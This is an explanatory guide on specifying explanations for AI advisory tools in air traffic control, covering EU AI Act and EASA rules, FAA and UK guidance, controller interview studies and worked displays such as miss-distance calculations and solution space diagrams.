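The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The later date matters little to control rooms, because Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products under Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), by ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, likewise assigns traffic management infrastructure to the 2027 date and gives vehicle safety components as an example for 2028.

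Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The others, including any on human oversight, are still in development, so a provider designing for Article 14 today has to work from the legal text.

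If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. This exemption covers the type and model, so a road operator could buy a new copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2027 without the rules applying. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline will apply to many road control rooms, though perhaps not to a private motorway company.

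It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. It can be significant for operators, because the retrained model may fail in situations that the previous version handled well. Until someone settles this, a contract can require the supplier to report every retraining and describe what changed.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not, to take measures that support the AI literacy of the staff who use them. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, so organisations no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Teaching operators how a tool tends to fail would be an obvious way to comply.

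### How Article 108 reaches air traffic control

Regulation 2018/1139 is the EU's basic law on civil aviation safety. The Commission makes more detailed regulations under it, usually from EASA's proposals. *Article 108* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the AI Act amends the basic law to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI systems that are safety components. The Digital Omnibus inserted the same duty into seven more articles of the aviation law because the original list of articles was incomplete.

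Article 108 places the duty on the Commission alone, so neither a supplier nor an air navigation service provider can breach it. The phrase "take into account" also leaves room for different wording. The Commission has to consider aviation's technical and regulatory peculiarities and leave the existing approval procedures in place. Still, the European Union expects the sector laws in Section B to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Articles 13 and 14 are therefore a reasonable forecast of what aviation rules will eventually require.

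Annex I lists the basic aviation law only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft, so a conflict-resolution tool for controllers does not appear to be high-risk under either annex. Article 108 still applies to the tool, because it depends on whether the AI is a safety component. As a result, the literacy duty in Article 4 seems to apply to air navigation service providers now.

### What binds a controller's tool today

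The binding rules for an AI advisory in a European control centre are currently the ordinary ones, mainly Regulation 2017/373, which governs air traffic service providers. A provider that wants to introduce the advisory "turn B left 10 degrees" must assess the safety of the change to its whole functional system, including people, procedures and equipment. A competent assessment would therefore consider what happens if the controller accepts a wrong turn.

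Regulation 2017/373 has no human-factors requirements for the design of controllers' equipment. Its section on human factors covers the controllers themselves, including their stress, fatigue, rosters and use of alcohol or drugs. Makers of large passenger aircraft, by contrast, must meet explicit requirements on whether pilots can understand and use flight-deck equipment. A supplier could therefore deliver a system that makes black-box recommendations without breaching any specific design rule in the regulation. Any objection would have to come from the provider's safety assessment or from the authority that reviews it.

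EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list this regulation for amendment, along with those on controller licensing and ground equipment. They divide the work into a general framework for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to comply, and adaptations for each area of aviation.

### What EASA has proposed

EASA published the general framework first, on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and opened a three-month consultation. An NPA is a draft for comment and is not binding. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the draft consists of detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance. Such material normally ranks below regulations and shows applicants how to meet them. EASA presents the draft as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and says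 it should maintain aviation's current level of safety.

EASA told Halldale that its draft would initially cap how safety-critical an AI system may be and would not allow a system to keep learning while in operation. This would rule out a tool whose supplier promises that it "adapts continuously to your controllers". Developers would instead train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented change process. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators and detect deviations from them.

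The framework's practical force depends on a second NPA, which would connect it to the regulations that providers must obey. This NPA is planned for 2026, according to the EASA announcement carried in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A paper that EASA prepared for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second proposal. Even if the second NPA appears on schedule, it will also be a draft. Consultation, an EASA opinion and a Commission decision would normally have to follow before any new obligation was added to Regulation 2017/373.

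EASA's Concept Paper is a series of technical guidance that is separate from the NPA and predates it. The latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and still labels it "proposed" on the consultation page. EASA expects Issue 03 to be the last Concept Paper under its current AI roadmap.

Neither issue of EASA's guidance is law. The foreword to Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, states that the document is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and a disclaimer adds that following it does not guarantee approval. But the document also explains how EASA can use its contents in a particular certification project, for example through a Certification Review Item, which records how the project will deal with a question the existing rules do not settle. The guidance can then become very hard for that applicant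 to ignore.

A team specifying a tool now might therefore work from Issue 02, read Proposed Issue 03 for topics Issue 02 doesn't cover, such as reinforcement learning, and compare both with NPA 2025-07 to see which ideas EASA is carrying over into rules. It can also write the relevant objectives into the supplier's contract, which will bind the supplier whatever the Commission does later.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

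The FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it buys many of these tools. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers FAA systems that support air traffic control, traffic flow management and equipment maintenance. It focuses on decision support tools, including those that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend a plan to resolve a conflict. The guidance therefore applies to an advisory such as "turn B left" and to a flow-planning system like SMART.

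The guidance is not a regulation. Smith and colleagues wrote it for human-factors specialists, developers, systems engineers and the programme managers who acquire FAA systems. The programme managers may matter most, because a supplier has to meet any recommendation they copy into a contract. This could happen much faster than European rulemaking, but some programmes might adopt the advice while others leave it out.

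The EU's AI Act is not part of UK law, although the UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposes a special condition, an extra requirement for a design with features that the normal certification rules do not cover adequately. The document draws on EASA's framework, including its sections on explainability and safety risk mitigation, and acknowledges the usual criticism that learned models are black boxes. But it concerns aircraft airworthiness, so for a controller's tool it is at best a hint that the CAA would ask questions similar to EASA's. A UK provider should ask the CAA directly before settling a specification.

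### A fixed threshold or a sliding scale

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable and explicitly includes air traffic control in that view. In its comments to Halldale, the association also argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aviation system. One of its reasons is that a model may produce an invented solution without alerting the user when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

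IFATCA, the controllers' federation, emphasizes tacit knowledge, which is compatible with these demands but leads to different work. Developers can make a system traceable largely through documentation and logs, but to respect tacit knowledge they have to involve controllers in the design and find out what they notice that the model never receives, such as the position of aircraft C.

In its conference paper, EASA argues that the effort spent on assurance should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. It applies this to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification. This approach has an advantage over a fixed threshold, which would hold a program that sorts old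 radar recordings to the same standard as one that turns aircraft. A fixed threshold might also exclude a conflict detector that nobody can fully explain but that finds conflicts controllers miss.

How much scrutiny a tool needs then depends on what counts as verification. Experiments on automation bias suggest that controllers do not always check an advisory before giving the instruction, and a controller who reads only the explanation has not checked the advice independently. EASA's principle is sound, but a supplier who argues for light scrutiny because controllers verify every advisory should need more than a job description to show that they do. The evidence would have to come from trials in which some of the advice is wrong.

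The same paper lists questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". For the advisory on aircraft B, an applicant could answer by stating how many seconds a controller has left after the advice appears and how many a proper check takes on a busy afternoon.

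## Decide which outputs need an explanation, how much and when

Reading an explanation takes time that an operator could have spent on the traffic, so a specification has to state which outputs need one. EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance can help a purchaser decide. Its section on operational explainability sets ten objectives for applicants, EXP-10 to EXP-19, which a purchaser can follow in the same order.

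The team first lists the system's outputs and states which ones need an explanation and why (EXP-10). It then decides how to make each explanation clear (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12), how detailed to make it, and whether users can change the level of detail (EXP-13 and EXP-14). The team also decides when each explanation appears, what users can request (EXP-15 and EXP-16), and how to make sure the explanation is valid (EXP-17). EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover warnings that the system is outside its limits.

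### List the outputs and the decisions they support

It helps to define an output narrowly. A system that displays "turn B left 10 degrees" has produced at least three outputs: the prediction that aircraft A and B will come too close, the choice to move B, and the direction and size of the turn. The prediction needs little explanation, because a controller can check it against the two tracks. The choice of B needs more explanation if the controller would have moved A.

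For each output, the list should name the person who receives it, the decision that person makes with it, and how they could tell that it was wrong. The last entry is the most useful for judging how much an explanation is needed. An explanation adds little if everything needed to spot an error is already on the screen, but the need is high if the error would lie in data that the operator can't see. The same output can appear twice, because EASA counts both controllers and room supervisors as users. A supervisor deciding whether to open another sector has different questions from the controller who is about to turn B.

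The list should also include the absence of an alert. Operators may treat it as information, but there is nothing on the screen to attach an explanation to, so training and warnings have to cover that case.

### How the need changes with the level of AI

EASA expects no special explanation at Level 1A, where the system only helps gather and analyse information, because the user's work hardly changes. One example EASA gives is an AI-enhanced conflict probe that analyses climb profiles. At Level 1B, the system supports a decision, and the explanation must enable the user to make it.

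From Level 2A the system also acts, so users need to know what it has decided or done. At Level 2B the user and the system can negotiate. A controller might propose climbing B instead, and the system would have to respond to that proposal as well as justify its own. At Level 3A the explanation has to give someone who has not been watching the system continuously enough information to override it. At Level 3B there is no end user, so operational explanation is no longer needed, but engineers and investigators still need development explainability.

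The judgement on Level 1A is open to doubt. In Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers found only a quarter of the conflicts that a miss-prone detection aid failed to flag. Detection aids are typical Level 1A tools. Controllers using such a tool need to know which aircraft and which kinds of manoeuvre it takes into account, and a specification can require this information at Level 1A too.

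Proposed Issue 03, EASA's 2026 draft, extends the guidance to Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability and describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person.

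Remote oversight makes the explanation harder to write. Someone who is called to A and B with four minutes left has to learn what the traffic is, what the system has already tried and why human help is needed before choosing a turn. The new Level 0 removes the need for explanations during operations, because the system has no direct contact with end users.

A contract should quote the objectives in full, because their numbers could change in a later issue. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has yet to respond to comments on its separate rule proposal, so the binding text could differ again.

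### What eight controllers wanted explained

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers which explanations they need, something designers often guess. The controllers came from four countries on three continents and had an average of 7.8 years' experience, and three were instructors. Each took part in a video session lasting 2 to 3.5 hours.

The controllers first discussed AI and their own training. They then imagined that an AI had detected a conflict in a busy sector at peak traffic and proposed a solution. The researchers presented eleven goals that might make someone want an explanation, adapted from a framework for other uses of AI, such as estimating house prices. For each goal, the controllers said whether they would accept the advice, whether they needed an explanation and what it should contain. They then ranked or grouped the goals.

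All eight needed an explanation to write a report, and seven needed one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six needed one to learn from the AI, and six to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They also expressed a strong need for an explanation when checking whether the advice was safe, or when the AI seemed to favour higher aircraft over equally urgent lower ones.

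Controllers were split on whether they needed an explanation to resolve a disagreement with the AI, modify its advice slightly, or weigh the effect on another sector. In each case, four of the eight needed one and the rest either did not or were undecided. When they doubted a system because it was new to them, five thought an explanation unnecessary, one needed it and two wanted it on request. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven did not need an explanation and one wanted it only on request.

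The rankings look almost like the reverse of these counts. Ensuring safety ranked highest, with a median rank of 1.5. Writing reports and informing supervisors ranked lowest, at 9.25 and 9.5, because controllers saw them as paperwork or management matters that did not affect live traffic. The differences in rank were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people. Even so, a supplier who built what most controllers asked for would produce a tool for writing reports, which controllers ranked near the bottom.

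One likely reason for the mismatch is that an explanation for a report takes no attention from controllers while aircraft are moving. Two of the eight controllers said that explanations for learning from the AI or understanding its inconsistencies mattered more after operations than during them. The counts may therefore partly reflect when controllers have time to read.

Controllers also differ on whether they want an explanation when they disagree with the AI, and time again seems to explain much of the split. One said they mostly need no explanation for an advisory they have rejected, and mentioned the extra time it takes to analyse the reasoning. Another thought an explanation could change their decision completely, and others pointed out that the AI might have detected something they had missed. Fennedy and colleagues recommend explaining why the system did not choose the alternative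 the controller had in mind. If the controller wanted to climb aircraft B, "traffic above" is more useful than three reasons for turning left. But the system has no information about what the controller had in mind, so it must either let them point to an alternative or have answers ready for the few obvious ones.

These are opinions about an imaginary advisory. Nobody in the study had to catch a wrong advisory, and Fennedy and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. The eleven goals are a good checklist for EXP-10, and a team can go through them with its own controllers in an afternoon. The controllers' answers will show what they want to know, which may differ from what would stop them from making a mistake.

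### When the operator agrees with wrong advice

All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and hardly any would ask why. That is reasonable if the two judgements are independent, but often they won't be. A model trained on controllers' past decisions may share their outdated habits, such as the left turns around the closed military area. Both may also lack the same information. And a controller who reads the advisory before forming a plan has no independent judgement to compare it with.

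Suppose a system gives 20 wrong advisories, and for 8 of them the controller had the same wrong solution in mind. The interviews suggest that controllers ask for an explanation in roughly half of disagreements and one in eight agreements. At those rates, they would read 6 explanations in the 12 disagreements and 1 in the 8 agreements. An explanation that appears only on request is therefore most likely to be missing when the controller agrees with a wrong advisory and doesn't suspect an error.

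Without being asked, the system should therefore show what it took into account. Reasons in favour of the turn are a poor choice for this, because a controller who already agrees will only agree more strongly. In the example where aircraft C's position never reached the model, "passes 6 miles behind A" supports the mistake. If the radar display marked every aircraft included in the calculation, C would be unmarked, right beside B's new track.

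This works even if the system cannot detect that C is missing, because it only has to report which aircraft it used. But people notice a mark more easily than the lack of one, so a busy controller might overlook that C is unmarked. A trial would have to test whether this happens.

### Choose content that could count against the advice

EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous. EASA takes this to mean that users perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of their task and can act on them. In interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, one controller said that simple keywords would be enough, and another preferred text or graphics over audio, which controllers can mishear.

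EXP-12, on relevance, is harder to meet. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. Even a clear explanation fails this test if it makes good and bad advice sound equally sensible.

EASA suggests six kinds of content for an explanation. Three of them, the system's goal, history and usual reasoning, stay much the same from one advisory to the next. The goal might be to keep aircraft 5 miles apart while adding as little distance as possible to their routes. The history covers the assumptions and context of the model's training, such as whether the military area was active in most of the data. The usual reasoning might be that the system moves whichever aircraft will reach the crossing point second, and can include the steps involved and the weight of each factor.

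The other three can change every time. Contextual elements are what the system selected and analysed in this case, such as aircraft and weather. Strategic aspects are trade-offs, for instance between a short detour for B and a smaller margin from A. Sources are where the data came from, which matters when two sources disagree. In EASA's example, two pilots need to know they are both relying on the same weather information.

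A controller with only seconds to decide should not have to read information that was also true of the last 50 advisories. That information belongs mainly in training, which leaves the screen free for what is particular to the current conflict. Training material can still become outdated, as the closure of the military area shows, so someone has to review it whenever the airspace or the model changes.

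### Set the detail by time and knowledge, not by trust

EXP-13 concerns the level of abstraction, EASA's term for how much detail an explanation contains. More detail may improve understanding, but it takes effort to absorb. Too little detail can leave the user unable to follow what the system is doing. The right amount depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and users' general trust in the system.

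The controller who must check an advisory in less than 18 seconds for the tool to save any time can read only about 24 words of explanation. This rough estimate assumes 2 seconds to notice the advisory, 10 to look at the surrounding traffic, and 6 to read at about four words a second. One radio call would use up the reading time, so a dozen words is a more realistic limit.

Experienced controllers can reasonably be given shorter explanations, because they can fill in steps that a novice needs to see. Trust in the system is a much worse reason to shorten an explanation. EASA suggests that users who trust a system might accept fewer details, while those with little trust might request more. Users who trust a system probably will accept less detail, but designing explanations on that basis is dangerous. Trust grows during long periods of correct advice, which is also when complacency sets in.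 If explanations shrink at the same time, controllers have less to check against when they are already less inclined to check. They then find fewer errors, and their trust grows further.

The interviews also cast doubt on the second half. Five of the eight controllers thought an explanation unnecessary when they distrusted the system. One said that distrust makes people sceptical of any explanation the AI gives. Most of the group would reject the advice in that situation and rely on their own judgement.

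EASA does list trust as one factor among several, and says that a good explanation need not increase it. A warning about a malfunction, for example, should lower trust. Waller's slides from November 2025 show that EASA planned to move over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors guidance, which also contains the objectives on explanation. That guidance would be a natural place to reconsider the advice on trust. EASA's 2026 conference paper says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, which is a safer principle.

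Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust how detailed explanations are where the system allows customisation. The designer can set a default, users can choose their own setting in advance, or the system can adapt to circumstances within limits fixed in the design. Several controllers in the interviews wanted to be able to switch explanations on and off. Switching off the supporting reasons seems fine, but the aircraft considered, any missing data and the resulting separation should always stay on the screen, because the people most likely to switch them off are those who have stopped expecting errors.

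A system that adjusts the level of detail automatically needs the same minimum. If it hides detail as traffic builds up, it will show the least when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, which is when experiments have found complacency.

### Decide what comes before, during and after the decision

Operators can get some of the explanation in training, before they use the system. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn there about how a system works and later use to interpret its behaviour themselves. A controller who knows that the system always tries turns before climbs does not need that explained in every advisory.

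Instructors already train air traffic controllers in a similar way. All eight controllers interviewed said explanations were very important in their own training. Instructors paused the simulator to explain a complicated situation, pointed at the radar screen, and went over recordings or written notes afterwards. But different instructors explained the same scenario differently, and some found it hard to put into words a skill that had become automatic. One controller said that trainees could be judged for asking a question that others considered foolish.

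Training for an AI tool should therefore include cases in which the tool is wrong and explain why, without relying on trainees to ask. When the supplier retrains the model, what controllers have learned about its usual reasoning may become false, and nothing on the screen will show this, so they need a briefing on what has changed in each new version.

Under EXP-15, the applicant should set the timing of explanations during operations according to the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. EASA's advice is contradictory for an urgent traffic conflict, which is both tactical and time-critical. EASA says that the more a piece of information concerns short-term, tactical matters, the more it should come before the decision. But it also says that users in a time-critical situation neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation.

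The conflict mostly disappears if the system separates the facts the controller needs to judge the turn from the explanation of why it chose that turn. At Level 1B the controller makes the decision, so the facts have to arrive with the advisory, but the explanation can wait until traffic is quieter. If even the essential facts take too long to read, the system has to give its advice earlier rather than shorten them further. Otherwise the controller can only obey the advice or ignore it.

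EXP-16 requires explanations, or further details, to be available on request. The controllers suggested a "Why?" button that brings up a short text or highlights the relevant traffic, and a simple way to preview what would happen if they accepted a recommendation. One wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. For later review, the controllers wanted explanations alongside the radar playback, since "vector left" means little without a picture of the traffic. The explanations for reports also belong there, provided the system has recorded the information it had at the time.

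### Check validity and set the warnings

EXP-17 makes the applicant responsible for the validity of each explanation, but EASA does not suggest any means of meeting it, although it does for clarity, relevance and detail. A purchaser therefore has to find its own. One simple test is to change the factor that the explanation mentions. If the explanation for turning B left is to avoid a storm to the east, the tester removes the storm from the input and runs the case again. If the advice stays the same, the storm may not have been the reason. But it could still have been the reason if a second factor was enough to produce the same turn, so the tester should also vary combinations of factors.

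A valid explanation can still misinform the controller, as "no other traffic affected" would in the example with C. The specification should require wording that describes the calculation, such as "checked against A and two others", rather than the actual traffic.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover situations in which the AI's advice may be unsound. Developers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the AI is built to handle, and the system monitors whether it is still within those conditions and how confident it is in its output. EXP-19 requires users to receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation, and EXP-18 requires their training and instructions to include procedures for responding. According to Halldale's article, EASA requires operational explainability for much the same reason, so that operators understand a system's limitations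 and can intervene safely.

A warning should include what is missing and what the controller needs to do, as in "No weather data since 14:05, check storms yourself." A message such as "low confidence" leaves the controller to work out both. The specification should also define when the system stops giving advice, because controllers would soon stop noticing frequent warnings, and a busy person may follow advice even when it comes with a warning.

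### Three outputs worked through

The table applies the procedure to three outputs. The times for the conflict come from the running example, and those for the arrival sequence come from a design for the tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The times for the flow restriction are assumptions that a team should replace with its own.

| Output | Decision | Time available | Content | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
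| Urgent conflict advisory: "turn B left 10 degrees" | The controller turns B, or chooses another solution | About 90 seconds until the turn no longer works; less than 18 seconds to check it | Resulting distance from A; aircraft included in the calculation; missing data | With the advisory, unasked; "why not climb?" on request; full reasons in playback |
| Arrival sequence: a new landing order | The tower controller follows the new order or keeps the old one | Under 10 seconds in busy traffic; up to a minute in quiet periods | New order and times; what caused the change; data behind it | Order and cause at the moment of change; data on request; log after the shift |
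| Flow restriction: fewer flights through a sector in three hours' time | The flow manager imposes, changes or rejects the limit | 10 to 30 minutes | Forecast traffic and capacity, with their uncertainty; age of the weather and staffing data; alternatives and who would be delayed | Everything before the decision; an update if the forecast changes |

The conflict row leaves out most of the usual reasons for the advice because, although true, they are no use to the controller in the time available. It includes only information that could lead the controller to reject the turn.

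*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Alicante design, which sorts explanations into layers, each with a target reading time. The layers are based on a psychological theory that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. An overview of the traffic should take less than 5 seconds to absorb, a changed sequence with its immediate explanation less than 10 seconds, and the complete data behind the change less than a minute. A log for use after the shift may take up to 5 minutes. Controllers open the deeper layers only when they have time. The time targets are design goals from early sessions with simple prototypes, not measured reading times.

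The software at Alicante estimates when each arrival will land, then searches for the order of landings and departures that uses the runway for the least total time. Its standard explanation for an aircraft's place in the order is "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. Venditti and colleagues chose this as the most concise of several versions. It is quick to read, and a controller can compare the time with their own estimate. But the time is itself a result of the optimisation, so it mostly restates the answer. When two aircraft swap places, the sample text gives the new order and times but not the cause, such as an arrival slowing down or a departure starting its engines. A controller who knew the cause could object that the departing aircraft isn't ready. Adding the cause would take only three or four words, so the table includes it in the first layer.

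The explanation for the flow restriction can include far more detail, and it needs more because nobody can check a forecast for three hours ahead by looking at the radar. The flow manager depends on knowing where the numbers came from and how uncertain they are. The European research project TAPAS worked on both flow management and conflict resolution. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the project calibrated the detail and range of its explanations in real-time simulations with Spanish controllers, trainers and industry representatives. A team could use the same method to replace the assumed times in the table.

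Several people may also handle a flow restriction, as in the FAA's SMART system, where local managers decide on recommendations that start in Washington. If a local manager receives only "ten fewer flights an hour", without the reasons, the person with the authority to refuse the recommendation can't see what it is based on. The specification should therefore list which parts of the explanation are sent with the restriction, starting with the forecast it depends on and when that forecast was last updated.

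## Choose the form of the explanation

A display can support the advisory "turn B left 10 degrees" by explaining how the model arrived at it, or by showing evidence that the turn is safe, regardless of the model's reasons. Most explainable AI techniques explain the model. A controller with seconds to decide often finds the safety evidence more useful, and in this case producing it takes only some geometry.

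### Check the turn without looking inside the model

The miss distance is how far apart two aircraft will be at their closest point of approach. Let *r* be B's position relative to A, and *v* its velocity relative to A. If both aircraft hold their level, speed and heading,

miss distance = |*r* × *v*| / |*v*|

where *r* × *v* means *r*ₓ*v*ᵧ − *r*ᵧ*v*ₓ. Put the crossing point at (0, 0) and count miles east and north as positive. A is at (−40, 0) and moves at (8, 0) miles a minute, while B is at (0, −42) and moves at (0, 8). So *r* is (40, −42), *v* is (−8, 8), and *r* × *v* is 320 − 336 = −16. Dividing 16 by |*v*|, which is 11.3, gives 1.4 miles. The formula holds only while the aircraft are getting closer. Once they diverge, the smallest distance is the present one.

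A left turn of 10 degrees changes B's velocity to (−1.39, 7.88), and the same steps give 6.5 miles. The table adds other turns, assuming B turns immediately.

| Instruction to B | Miss distance from A | Where B passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 miles | Behind A |
| Left 5 degrees | 3.9 miles | Behind A |
| Left 10 degrees | 6.5 miles | Behind A |
| Left 15 degrees | 9.0 miles | Behind A |
| Right 5 degrees | 1.1 miles | Ahead of A |
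| Right 10 degrees | 3.6 miles | Ahead of A |
| Right 15 degrees | 6.2 miles | Ahead of A |

Controllers at a busy position don't work this out in their heads, but a measuring tool on the radar display can calculate it. The figures show the controller that the advised turn clears the 5-mile limit by 1.5 miles, that half the turn would not be enough, and that the same turn to the right would fail. The controller can check this without knowing how the turn was chosen.

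The check covers only one pair of aircraft, though. If B holds its new heading, the formula gives a miss distance of 0.9 miles from aircraft C, to the west. The tool will calculate that distance only if it has C's position and a person or program requests the calculation for C.

Wrong data can be worse than missing data, because the information on the screen is then consistent. Suppose the system places aircraft A 7.5 miles behind its true position. It advises turning B right 5 degrees and displays a comfortable miss distance of 6.6 miles as evidence, but the true miss distance is 1.1 miles. A controller could catch the error if the measuring tool used radar and the model used positions broadcast by the aircraft, because the two figures would differ. If both use the same feed, the tool repeats the model's error. A purchaser should therefore ask which data each one uses.

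This kind of evidence is enough for a controller checking whether a turn keeps known aircraft apart. It isn't enough for an engineer looking for the outdated habit of turning northbound traffic left, because each of those turns may pass the geometric check. It also can't replace an explanation when the operator has nothing to check against, as with a traffic forecast for three hours ahead. If the model picks a strange turn when an ordinary one looks just as safe, the controller may need to know why the model chose it to find out whether they have overlooked something.

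### Draw the safe and unsafe headings

A solution space diagram shows the result of the same calculation for every heading and speed an aircraft could take. It surrounds the aircraft's symbol and marks in red the choices that would lead to a loss of separation. At B's present speed, the red zone caused by A runs from about 7 degrees left to 13 degrees right. A turn of 10 degrees left or 15 degrees right is therefore clear, but a turn of 10 degrees right is in the red zone.

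If the system has C's position, a second red zone covers left turns of up to about 60 degrees. The advised turn is now in a red zone, and the smallest safe turn, in steps of 5 degrees, is 15 degrees right. The controller can see all this without being told why the model recommended a left turn.

*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares this diagram with two related ones. One marks the conflict zones along an aircraft's planned track, and the other marks where a controller could safely add a single waypoint to the route. The heading diagram has moved beyond the laboratory as the basis for Maastricht's LORD display. TU Delft (2024), whose researchers supplied the underlying idea, reports that the Maastricht centre handles up to 5,500 flights a day.

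The diagram shows storms, military areas and the neighbouring sector's expectations only if the designer included them, and the space around a missing aircraft looks clear, so controllers can easily mistake clear space for permission. The zones' sharp edges are also misleading, because wind or a pilot's slow response can move them. In heavy traffic, overlapping zones make it hard to tell which aircraft caused which zone, so it helps if clicking on a zone highlights its aircraft.

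A what-if probe lets controllers test their own plans. They might drag B's heading to right 15 and read off 6.2 miles. The result has to appear almost immediately, or the probe interrupts their work. Zou and Borst's group built a route planner with this use in mind that found a conflict-free path in a Dutch sector in 3.2 milliseconds on average. However, a probe shows results only for the options a controller tries, so someone who tests only the advised turn will see it confirmed without seeing any alternatives.

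### Show what the system tried

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues used a system's discarded attempts as an explanation. The system ran a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the better ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them. It scored each candidate on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many turns they made. A heat map overlaid the attempted trajectories, with green areas for safe ones and red areas for conflicts. A controller can use it to judge which other trajectories would work and how long a turn can be delayed.

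The colours depend on where the algorithm searched, so a blank area may be one it never tried. The map can also mislead because it colours each aircraft's path separately, although each candidate solution covers all the aircraft together. In the running example, turning B left 10 degrees leaves the aircraft 6.5 miles apart, and turning A right 15 degrees instead leaves them 6.2 miles apart, so both paths should be green. But if the controller gives both instructions, each aircraft turns to pass behind the other and they pass only 1.1 miles apart.

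The same researchers made a storyboard, which shows the solution as a sequence of pictures, along with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who waits. For A and B, the limit picture might show that after two minutes the 10-degree turn gives only 4.5 miles of separation, so B has to turn 15 degrees. This is more useful evidence than the alternative, which the algorithm ranks as inferior by its own criteria, when a controller may care about something else.

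Their simplest display, which they call a black box, already showed the minimum distance between the aircraft. It was not quite a black-box recommendation by the definition used here, because the controller had the most useful figure before any explanation appeared.

### Mark the aircraft and draw the plan

Highlighting can show a controller which aircraft led to an advisory. Procter and colleagues tested it with two experimental software agents that control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and highlights any aircraft that might lose separation with the selected one. Falcon plans for many aircraft at once. It highlights the aircraft that constrain the selected one, then the aircraft that constrain those, and draws the resulting plans.

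The marks helped controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster. At that rate, closing the gap by 5 miles takes 25 minutes, and the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. The marks didn't help when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. The controllers could tell which traffic mattered, but they still couldn't see why Hawk kept giving the headings.

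A specification needs to distinguish "relevant" aircraft from the larger set the system "considered". If a display marks only relevant aircraft and C is unmarked, the system may have checked C and found it harmless, or it may have no record of C. A faint mark for every aircraft in the calculation and a bold one for those that limited the choice would remove the ambiguity.

A displayed plan shows what happens after the turn. A controller who sees "Left 10, then back on route once past A" can object that B will return too late for the next sector. Falcon's plans showed more than Hawk's marks, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret". A drawn line also looks more final than it is, because a system that recalculates every few seconds may replace it.

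### Answer "why not the other turn?"

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this from the psychologist Hilton, who argued that every "why" implies a "rather than". A contrastive explanation compares the system's choice with that alternative, known as the foil, and leaves out what the two have in common.

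In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for a ship's collision avoidance system. The planner gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty score, which is the sum of seven terms, including collision risk, breaches of the rules of navigation and departures from the planned course. The program finds the term on which the chosen manoeuvre improves most on the foil, then translates it into something a navigator understands, such as the distance at the closest point of approach. A strength of this method is that the explanation draws on the numbers the planner used to choose. Four marine officers tried it and found it most valuable with several ships around, though it could add to their workload.

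A poorly chosen foil can make a true explanation misleading. For aircraft B, "right 10 gives only 3.6 miles" is true, but it is not an objection to right 15, which the controller may have had in mind and which gives 6.2. Jose and colleagues avoid this by using the best manoeuvre of the kind in question as the foil, which here would be right 15. The explanation might then be that right 15 is a bigger turn than left 10, which is honest but much less persuasive.

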